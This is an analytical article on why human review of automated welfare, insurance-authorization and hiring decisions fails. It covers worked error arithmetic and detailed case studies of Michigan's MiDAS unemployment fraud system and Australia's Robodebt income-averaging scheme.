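# Failed human review in automated benefits and hiring decisions

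## What human review of an automated decision is, and how its failure is measured

In human review of an automated decision, a person examines a computer system's output, either before it takes effect or afterwards, on a sample or on appeal. Governments use automated systems to determine who gets a benefit and who must repay one, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Both often respond to criticism of these systems by pointing to the person who reviews the output.

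Suppose a woman applies for welfare. Software compares the income she declared with the income in a government database, finds a mismatch and flags her claim, meaning it marks the claim as suspect. The claim then goes to a caseworker, who can call the applicant, learn that the database still lists a job she left months ago, and pay the claim. The caseworker can also refuse the claim, which is an adverse decision. That term also covers a cut, a debt, a finding of fraud and, in hiring, a rejection. Human review has failed if the caseworker refuses the claim because of the flag and the database was wrong.

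Caseworkers in one Dutch city work in roughly this way with Avola, a program that holds the welfare rules in coded form and recommends whether a claimant qualifies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how the city governs the program. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. Quality-assurance staff check whether caseworkers had good reason to depart from a recommendation. The city does not track error metrics, so nobody can tell whether caseworkers catch the program's errors. Its assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". De Troya and colleagues report no actual wrongful denial, but they describe how one could happen. An out-of-date record could produce a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker who trusts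 the program because it supposedly just applies the law could then deny benefits to an eligible person.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that policies requiring human review rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively.

### Where a person can stand

A person can take part in an automated decision process in at least five places, and an agency can describe any of them as human involvement. Someone may enter the data, such as a clerk typing in wages or a nurse filling in an assessment form. An investigator may gather facts about a case the system has flagged. An official may sign off on a decision the system has drafted. An auditor may check a sample of decisions after they have gone out, and an appeal body may rehear the cases of people who complain. Data entry is not review,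 because the clerk never sees the system's output. A system auto-adjudicates when no person acts on the individual case before the decision goes out.

What happens if the person does nothing? Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build their classification on that point. A required sign-off is a "gate": no signature, no decision. A right to step in and veto is a "switch", because the decision takes effect unless somebody acts. The difference matters to a claimant, since an overworked official at a gate causes delay, while an overworked official at a switch lets the refusal through. Timing matters too. A weekly check of decisions already in force can improve next week's decisions, whereas a weekly check before their release can still stop a wrong one. Baum and Laux add that the right position is not enough, and that the person also needs the information, ability and authority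 to use it. (On their definition the data-entry clerk could count as a gate, which makes the same point rather well.)

The person's task within a single decision also varies. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) describe a range from giving a finished recommendation a yes-or-no approval to making the decision with the output as one tool among others. They find no concrete answer in existing research about which form suits public benefits. They also count simple rule-based programs as AI because such programs share the main risks: mistakes in turning rules into code, bad input data, and the loss of a person's judgement about unusual circumstances. Some specialists dispute this classification. Other systems produce a risk score, a number or class that ranks people by how likely error, fraud or poor fit is.

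An override is a decision to depart from the system's output. A reviewer may have the power to override only individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system that transcribes applicants' speech before evaluating them, and transcribes some applicants less accurately than others. In its example, the person who handles an application can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant afresh, but stopping the evaluation module is up to two other layers of staff, who monitor the system as a whole and its compliance with the rules. A recruiter could therefore correct a dozen bad evaluations and leave the fault in place, unless her reports reach the people who can stop the module.

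Operators may also have formal authority to override a system but not use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives two reasons in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): operators fear the consequences if the system later proves right, and they feel unqualified to challenge it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contradictory evidence, or without looking at the other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a caseworker acts on wrong advice, such as refusing a claim because of a false flag, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because no alert pointed it out. Experience may offer little protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found complacency, a related problem, in experts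 as well as novices.

Rubber-stamping is approving an automated output without weighing the case. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a quota. A caseworker with two hundred files to review in one afternoon may distrust the software and still approve everything. Agreement with the software doesn't prove rubber-stamping or automation bias. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) treats persistent agreement with a model, even when its prediction carries a warning, as consistent with rubber-stamping, but a careful reviewer of a very accurate model would also agree with it persistently. The distinction matters legally because UK data protection law attaches safeguards to significant decisions that lack "meaningful human involvement", which requires a person who can influence the outcome and has the competence and authority to change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly considers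 a decision to be in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it.

### The arithmetic of a review

Let a system raise $N$ flags, of which a share $p$ is correct. Reviewers look at every flag. Their catch rate $c$ is the share of the system's wrong adverse outputs that they stop. They also make the opposite mistake and clear a share $f$ of the correct flags. Every flag that they do not clear becomes an adverse decision. Then

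$$\text{wrong adverse decisions} = N(1-p)(1-c)$$

$$\text{right adverse decisions} = Np(1-f)$$

In an invented example, a system raises 10,000 flags, of which 40% are correct ($p = 0.4$). Reviewers catch half of the wrong flags ($c = 0.5$) and wrongly clear a tenth of the correct ones ($f = 0.1$). The 6,000 wrong flags then lead to 3,000 adverse decisions, and the 4,000 correct flags lead to 3,600. Although reviewers catch half of the wrong flags, about 45% of the 6,600 adverse decisions are wrong.

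The table varies the example. All its figures are invented, and each row starts from 10,000 flags.

| Situation | $p$ | $c$ | $f$ | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| The example above | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 45% |
| Reviewers clear flags at random | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3,960 | 2,640 | 60% |
| Same reviewers, better system | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 12% |
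| Same reviewers, worse system | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4,500 | 900 | 83% |

The reviewers in the last two rows have identical skill, but the share of wrong decisions differs by a factor of about seven, mostly because the flags differ in quality. With the flags of the original example, reviewers would need a catch rate of about 93% to bring the share of wrong decisions down to 10%.

The override rate, a popular statistic, doesn't show whether review reduces wrong decisions. The random reviewers override 3,400 flags, the same number as the reviewers in the original example, yet the share of wrong decisions is the same as it would be with no review. An agency that reports "our staff override a third of the system's recommendations" has shown that its staff can disagree with the system, but not that they tend to do so when the system is wrong.

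Measuring the catch rate is harder because it requires knowing which flags were wrong. An auditor who re-examines only the refusals can estimate the 45%, but can't estimate $c$ without also examining the flags that reviewers cleared. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists error detection rate and override frequency as example measures, and recommends samples that contain both positive and negative outcomes. It also recommends planting deliberate anomalies, provided the test harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Planted errors make the catch rate easier to measure because the auditor already knows the right answers, which isn't true of ordinary cases.

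The formulas cover only people whom the system flagged, and they weight every wrong decision equally, so a week's delay counts the same as a false finding of fraud.

### Reversal rate and error rate

Agencies and insurers often have appeal statistics but no audit. The reversal rate is the share of re-examined decisions that are overturned. It would equal the error rate if the people who appealed were a random sample and the appeal body always decided correctly. But people who appeal tend to have a stronger case, more help, or more to lose, and many people with a good case never appeal because they are ill, did not understand the letter, or assumed that the computer was right.

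If, in the invented example, 10% of the 3,000 people with a wrong decision appeal, and 2% of the 3,600 with a right decision do, a tribunal that never errs will hear 372 appeals and allow 300 of them. The reversal rate is then 81%, while the error rate across all decisions is still 45%. The other 2,700 wrong decisions stand because nobody appealed them.

Real figures show the same gap. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. For many services, they require prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, made with or without automation. Patients or their doctors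 appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Appeals therefore fully or partly overturned about 380,000 denials, or some 9% of the total. The appeal data give no information about whether the roughly 88% of denials that nobody appealed were correct.

An audit can estimate the error rate across all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians reviewed the medical records in a subset. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that were appealed that year. Both figures can be right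 because the reversal rate covers only appealed denials. Using it as the error rate for all denials would overstate the errors about sixfold.

In 2019, 7.5% of denials were appealed and roughly 6% of all denials were reversed, while the audit estimated that 13% were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected an error, more than half of the wrong denials would have stood. The comparison is rough because the audit covered only one week and only the largest insurers.

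Not every reversal corrects an error, however. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. Insurers also have their own reasons to reverse a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that appeals the insurer rejects go to an independent reviewer, and that losing there can damage the plan's public quality rating. A more recent KFF analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, reports that 67% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials were overturned. The drop from 81% does not establish that accuracy improved, because a change in who appeals could produce it just as well.

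### Kinds of evidence

An audit with a random sample is the best way to estimate an error rate, but it may reveal little about why reviewers let the errors through. A public inquiry with power to summon witnesses and documents is often good at explaining this, because it can establish what officials knew, what the caseworker's instructions were and who ignored the warnings. It does not have to measure how often errors occurred. Regulators' reviews tend to compare practice across several organisations, sometimes relying on what those organisations chose to disclose. Journalists may obtain internal documents and reach unhappy staff years before any official body does, but they cannot compel an answer, and readers cannot easily check an unnamed source.

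Court records need more care because they cover only disputes that somebody had the means to bring. They are valuable for showing how systems fail, but they cannot show how common failure is. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 US federal and state court dockets (the files of individual lawsuits) about disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits, and traced unlawful results to flawed data, design choices and inherent limits of the systems, all of which distorted the translation of statutes into code.

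The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings. When a US judge refuses to dismiss it, the judge has generally assumed that the alleged facts are true and decided only that they would support a legal claim. A settlement usually leaves the facts undecided as well. This matters most in hiring, where plaintiffs may allege disparate impact, a US legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A ruling that such a claim may proceed is not evidence that the software discriminated or that a recruiter failed to review its decisions.

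Each case in the following sections involves a documented harm or a formal finding, and some record of what people did in the process. The record for hiring is thinner and consists partly of allegations. In several cases nobody reviewed the decision at the decisive step, and these serve as comparisons because they come close to the row of the table in which $c$ is zero. All the cases drew attention because something went wrong or somebody claimed it had, so they are useful for studying how human review fails but are poor evidence of how often it does.

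## Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued tens of thousands of fraud findings against people who had claimed benefits. A computer made some of these findings alone, and employees helped make others. The agency later re-examined both kinds, which allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement.

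The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was a computer program that cost $47 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the project's contractor, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Employees considered the finding too punitive. So automation was partly meant to remove a check that employees were already applying, whether or not they applied it well.

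### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan's unemployment law, fraud requires an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS could find signs of an overpayment, but it could not establish what a claimant had intended.

MiDAS usually began by comparing the quarterly wages that employers reported for each worker with the benefits that worker had drawn. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13 and assigned the result to each week, a method called income spreading.

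Suppose a worker (an invented one) earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other nine. The employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. MiDAS turns this into $400 a week, and nine honest reports of zero now look like nine weeks of concealed wages. One real claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice attributing exactly $733.45 to her in every week of a 13-week period, which she cited as evidence of income spreading. (While in bankruptcy she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud, so her case doesn't establish that the finding was false.)

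After flagging a mismatch, MiDAS generated a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to the benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. Three of them led to a fraud finding even if the claimant denied intent: that the claimant needed the money, that someone else had certified for them, and that someone else had filed the claim for them. A victim of identity theft might well have chosen the last one.

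Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. If they didn't reply in time, the system found by default that they had intentionally misled the agency. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly put the burden of disproving a debt on the person who supposedly owed it.

MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it often sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had ended long before and who had little reason to expect one. For electronic users, it posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent a generic email that mentioned neither eligibility nor fraud. It also kept sending letters to addresses from which the post office had already returned mail. Some people did have notice, however. Someone checked the account of Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case, 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she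 admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails.

After finding fraud, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number, one about the overpayment and one about the fraud. The second did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally. A list of overpayments and penalties followed. The penalty was twice the overpaid amount for a first finding under $500 and four times the amount for $500 or more. Cahoo's alleged overpayment of $7,095 brought a penalty of $28,380. Interest was 1% a month.

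Claimants then had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If that failed, it sent requests to the federal and state tax authorities to intercept the claimant's refunds. The agency could take the rest from wages. It collected $5,983.71 in this way from Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, who said she had never received the questionnaires. The fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

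### What the employees did

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* eventually dropped their claim that people hardly ever reviewed MiDAS's findings, and argued instead that the review was cursory at best. The 2019 opinion in the case, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, gives the usual account that no human took part, but at that earlier stage the court was ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations.

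Case files and testimony show that both employees and MiDAS processed cases. A case moved through stages, from "created" and "opened" through fact finding to "determination issued" and "issue closed". The file listed either an employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage, and "batch" meant that MiDAS had changed the status by itself. An employee could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, which included opening a case after an employer's objection, typing in a claimant's reply, recording that no reply had come, and making the fraud finding. But an employee who made the finding followed the same decision trees as the computer, so her name in the file doesn't show that she weighed the case herself.

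Hyon Pak, one of the plaintiffs, had answered three paper questionnaires in 2012, before MiDAS existed, and ignored two more, apparently because he took them for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee entered his old answers and opened the cases. About four hours later, "batch" moved them from pending to closed. One employee nevertheless swore that she had adjudicated the claims, and another testified that she saw no evidence of auto-adjudication. The judge called the second employee's testimony remarkable.

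The evidence of human involvement is much stronger in Michelle Davison's case. All but one of the entries from the relevant period have an employee's name beside them, a claims examiner swore that he decided the case, and his manager approved the decision. The agency had mailed Davison a questionnaire in October 2014. A separate notice to the same address came back as undeliverable in November, and in December she phoned to say that she was living at a homeless shelter. The agency did not send the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 it found fraud even though she had not answered the accusation. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

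A careful reviewer would have lacked some of the evidence needed to check a case. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article republished by Government Technology, describes internal records and appeal decisions that the newspaper obtained. Faxed and mailed documents went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, and files from the previous computer system often lacked their source documents. In April 2014, a judge threw out one fraud finding after an agency representative confirmed that the claimant had correctly reported quitting his job. The judge blamed a MiDAS glitch, but the agency continued the automated findings for another 15 months.

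Employees who handled cases later in the process had even less chance to correct errors. The court's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes a collections manager who had no power to stop collection proceedings. When people phoned her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. In the bankruptcy unit, employees assembled files for the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents in them, and had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer who headed its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody followed his advice, though it is unclear from the record which director he told.

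### The re-examinations

In 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% doesn't apply to all 53,633 cases, because reviewers had not yet examined the rest, and employees had played some part in many of those.

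The agency turned to about 28,000 such cases in 2017. By May it had re-examined 14,454 and reversed 6,872, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final count from its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, and the state promised to refund more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). By then the state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*.

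| Re-examination | Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| 2017, to May | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final count, August 2017 | Computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final count, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Final count, both groups | | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

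The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The agency must also have used different definitions for different counts. In May it counted more than 20,000 cases as auto-adjudicated and about 28,000 as having staff involvement, but in August it counted 40,195 as resolved by the computer. In the litigation it estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings, or roughly 10,000, were potentially auto-adjudicated. The August announcement doesn't explain the definition behind its count.

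The number of people is uncertain too. The district court wrote of 67,740 individuals, but it was probably counting cases. Its figure is only one more than the sum of the 62,784 cases without an appeal and the 4,955 that the agency said appeals had resolved. The agency's total of 49,910 people is the better figure.

### Did the investigators help?

The reversal rate was 85% for the computer's findings and 44% for those that went to an investigator. These rates are not enough to determine what share of the errors investigators removed.

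If 1,000 flags were as accurate as those in the computer group, 150 would be correct and 850 wrong. To bring the wrong share down to 44% without clearing any correct flag, investigators would have to stop about 730 of the 850 wrong ones, or 86%. But if 56% of the flags they received had been correct, investigators could have approved every one and the later reversal rate would still have been 44%. The published counts fit both situations because they leave out the cases that investigators cleared at the time.

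The cases in the two groups probably did differ. The Department of Labor found that most of the misrepresentation cases it reviewed were decided automatically because the claimant hadn't returned the questionnaire. When Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its findings under the settlement of a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, its examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to reply. A group with many unanswered questionnaires was therefore bound to have a high reversal rate, however well or badly investigators did in the other group.

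Still, a 44% reversal rate among cases that a person had handled is a poor result, and the agency's breakdown of the reversals up to May helps explain it. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on quarterly wages spread evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Employees were involved in these cases, but the agency still used a formula that could not show when anyone had worked. In another 15%, reviewers contacted the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the information was on file but had arrived after the decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

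A reversed fraud finding did not always mean the claimant had been paid correctly. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the final review's reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The agency also reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do, so some dishonest claimants may have benefited. For those claimants, the review showed only that the agency had never proved its accusation. That matters a great deal to someone facing a fourfold penalty, but the "93% wrong" figure describes fraud findings, not overpayments.

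### Auditors, regulators and courts

The agency already had a warning in its appeal results. In early 2016, the state's Auditor General reported that judges affirmed only 8% of the misrepresentation findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%. In cases without a fraud accusation, they sided with the agency 21% of the time. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Only about 7% of the fraud cases in the August 2017 totals ended in an appeal, so the error rate in the rest could have been very different from 92%. But the 2016 re-examination produced a similar figure for cases that the computer had decided.

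A second audit, in April 2016, examined the quality of the agency's findings. The Auditor General concluded that the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information, and to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind an accusation. He classed this as a "material condition", the most serious category. He also reported a less serious problem with how the agency handled undeliverable mail.

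In September 2015, a federal Department of Labor administrator told the director of Michigan's unemployment agency, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system may not make a determination of fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. She had already switched off auto-adjudication for fraud in August, because employees had told her the system was finding fraud too often. In its formal report in November, the department criticised the agency for deciding intent without staff intervention, among other faults.

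Despite the number of lawsuits, courts have said relatively little about whether MiDAS was constitutional. In *Cahoo*, District Judge David Lawson found "strong evidence" in 2020 that its procedures failed basic requirements of due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a hearing before the state takes property. He wrote that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with averaged earnings is neither fair nor impartial. But he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because the level of human input varied from case to case. An employee's involvement could therefore complicate a claimant's lawsuit even if it hadn't improved the decision.

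The Sixth Circuit later granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey in a 2023 opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). The four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before they were accused, and the agency had sent them notices with appeal rights before it collected any money. The judges held that no clearly established law forbade this. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process, and auto-adjudication was not at issue in the appeal. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

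The other main case went further on remedies. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 before the deadline, but the agency intercepted his tax refund while his protest was unresolved. Three months later it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people may seek damages from the state for such violations of the Michigan constitution where no other adequate remedy exists. The court ruled on the allegations without finding that they were true. Bridge Michigan reported that the state spent $20 million that autumn to settle a class action over the false findings.

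### After employees took over

Since August 2015, the agency has required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case, and to contact the claimant or employer when necessary. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge halted collection on the old findings until employees had reviewed and affirmed each one, and Governor Rick Snyder signed a ban on fraud findings made without human involvement.

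This arrangement depended on having enough employees, and in the spring of 2020 the agency didn't. At the peak of the pandemic, weekly claims reached 77 times their usual level. According to *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency's reply to the Auditor General, it moved the entire Investigations Division to other work on March 28, 2020, returned a few employees in late May, and restored the division fully only in January 2021. It had also relaxed its fraud controls. Because of a programming error, from April 5 to May 19 people could file a claim and receive a first payment on the same day, before the fraud-screening program had processed the claim. A consultant estimated that $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion went to likely impostors between March and October 2020.

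Auditors now found mostly the opposite error, benefits paid to ineligible people. In January 2023 the Auditor General estimated that $10.2 billion had gone to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, and called for "improved human intervention" through adequate controls. Another audit that December found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

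The December audit also counted 2.1 million fraud investigations since January 2020. By December 8, 2022, the agency had closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS, and about 800,000 were open. These figures come from Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, published by the free-market Mackinac Center. They are not fully consistent, since a 72.7% closure rate would leave about 570,000 cases open. The agency had made no payment in nearly 80% of the open cases. Some of those claims were surely attempts at theft. Others may have come from eligible people who were waiting for someone to review their files before they could be paid. The reported figures don't separate the two groups.

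The surge in claims and the closure of the Investigations Division could explain much of the backlog. Neither the press coverage nor the agency's reply attributes it to the rule that employees must decide fraud cases. However, one part of the repair did make some cases harder to establish. A finding of intentional misrepresentation over unreported wages now requires a weekly breakdown of earnings, and the agency says it cannot establish a case when an employer fails to supply one. Income spreading had avoided this problem by making up the weekly figures.

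The agency agreed or partly agreed with most of the findings, but objected strongly to how the auditors presented them. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), its director, Julia Dale, called the January audit a rehash that left out both the causes of the problems and her reforms. Politicians of both parties had urged the agency to pay quickly, federal rules kept changing, and she had inherited MiDAS. By December the agency had reported charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

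That context largely explains the payments of spring 2020, but it explains less well why so many investigations were still open in December 2022, almost two years after the Investigations Division had reopened. In its reply, the agency acknowledges that nearly half of its checks of claimants against lists of newly hired workers were still open at the end of 2022, and had been open for an average of 316 days. It was recruiting 30 more temporary employees to work through them.

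## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the jobseeker payment cancellations

Between 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand money back from current and former welfare recipients whose declared earnings didn't match their tax records. By the usual estimate, it raised about A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Staff handled some of the cases using the same faulty rule as the computer, so the scheme is a good test of whether more human review would have prevented the harm. A later Australian programme failed differently, by cancelling jobseekers' payments without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate, a step the law required.

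### How averaging creates a debt

A recipient's benefit for each fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, checked these reports against the tax office's figures for annual wages. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes the calculation. The department divided a recipient's annual wages by 26 and assigned the result to every fortnight, much as Michigan's system did with quarterly wages. If the result was higher than the earnings reported, the department asked the recipient to prove that they hadn't under-reported. A recipient who couldn't prove it received a demand for repayment.

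A hypothetical worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights, so she owes nothing. But averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives her an income of $1,000 in each. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, someone earning $1,000 would get only $175. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in all.

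The table compares her with two other invented claimants. All three had annual wages of $26,000, received benefits for 13 fortnights and reported no earnings during those fortnights.

| When the claimant earned the $26,000 | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before claiming | $0 | $5,525 |
| Evenly through the year | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| While claiming | $7,800 | $5,525 |

Income averaging calculates the correct debt only for a claimant with steady wages. It charges an honest worker the same amount as one who hid $26,000 and owes more. A caseworker who has only the annual income figure and the claimants' reports of zero income can't tell these three cases apart, so she could do no better than clear flags at random.

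Uneven earnings are common among people who move on and off benefits. A Senate committee that examined the programme in 2022 called averaging unreliable for this reason, in a passage that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes. One witness, who rotated between day, afternoon and night shifts in a care service for young people, said this made it impossible to report earnings accurately. Honest people could therefore under-report too, and a mismatch was worth checking, but it couldn't establish that a debt existed or how large it was.

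### What compliance officers used to do

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches by hand. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to an account of the inquiry's findings on barnoldlaw (2023). For each file, an officer contacted the recipient and the employer. In the case of the invented worker, one call to the employer would have shown when she left.

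Robodebt moved this work to recipients. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Someone who didn't respond could face debt collectors and lose a tax refund.

The department launched its online platform in September 2016. By the weeks before Christmas, it was sending more than 20,000 automated notifications a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. One week's notifications thus matched a year of the old reviews, and checking them all in the old way would have taken about 50 times as many officers. (Not every notification was a debt. As BTW Media notes, a Senate committee warned that public use of the word "Robodebt" blurred opening letters with debt notices.)

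Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, lists the scheme's successive versions. The first, in 2015, was the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, in which staff worked through cases themselves. (PAYG, or pay as you go, is the system by which Australian employers withhold tax from wages.) The second, the Online Compliance Intervention, automated the comparison and the demand. The next two, Employment Income Confirmation and then Check and Update Past Income, relied more on staff again.

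The agency continued to use averaging through all these changes. When a difference between the two sets of figures remained unexplained, it could use the average to calculate the debt. Staff who handled such cases manually therefore divided by 26, as the computer did.

### Would more reviewers have prevented it?

In July 2023, the former judge Catherine Holmes delivered the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. She concluded that the decision to remove people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes another finding, that the department issued debts based on wrong or misapplied data "with no review".

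That account of the online version is convincing, because the officer the department removed had been an investigator. But it doesn't show that just any reviewer would have prevented the harm.

Suppose the department had placed an officer at the end of the online process. She has the tax office's figure, the recipient's reports and an instruction to average the wages if the recipient hasn't explained the difference. She divides $26,000 by 26, gets $1,000, and approves the debt of $5,525. She may suspect that the recipient was out of work, but her instructions give her no way to act on that suspicion. A supervisor checking her file would find that she had followed the procedure. To an outsider, her approval would look like automation bias, although she never trusted the figure.

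Later versions of the scheme brought staff back, but the department kept raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019. In September that year, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The extra staff may still have helped in some cases by reaching more recipients and obtaining payslips, which would have avoided averaging, but they couldn't make a debt lawful when nobody had any payslips.

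Officers could have stopped the false debts if they had been able to seek evidence from employers and close cases when the evidence was too weak. The old reviews came closer to this, but they were too slow for the department to process 20,000 cases a week. In that sense, Holmes's finding about automation is sound, because averaging let the department skip the slow part of the work and the computer let it do so on a huge scale.

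The online process followed rigid business rules, the instructions that determine what software does in each situation. If a recipient couldn't disprove the average, the rules prescribed a debt, with no option to record that the answer was unknown. Holmes recommended that agencies make such rules and algorithms available to independent experts, explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. She also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Outside experts could have spotted the division by 26 without examining any case files, whereas a caseworker checking one recipient at a time might never have had the chance to question it.

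Some staff did raise objections. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Others told the inquiry anonymously that they felt silenced, and some left the public service. A later report on the department's culture, described by SBS, found that intimidating senior leaders had made employees feel unable to raise risks. Holmes accordingly recommended that the agency consult frontline staff while designing programmes, and that managers review and respond to their feedback. Even caseworkers who can't override a rule can report that it produces nonsensical results, provided their superiors are willing to listen.

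### Reviews of the rule itself

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reheard benefit decisions, was one of several bodies with the power to question averaging itself. Its members ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department didn't apply those rulings to other recipients and went on averaging their wages.

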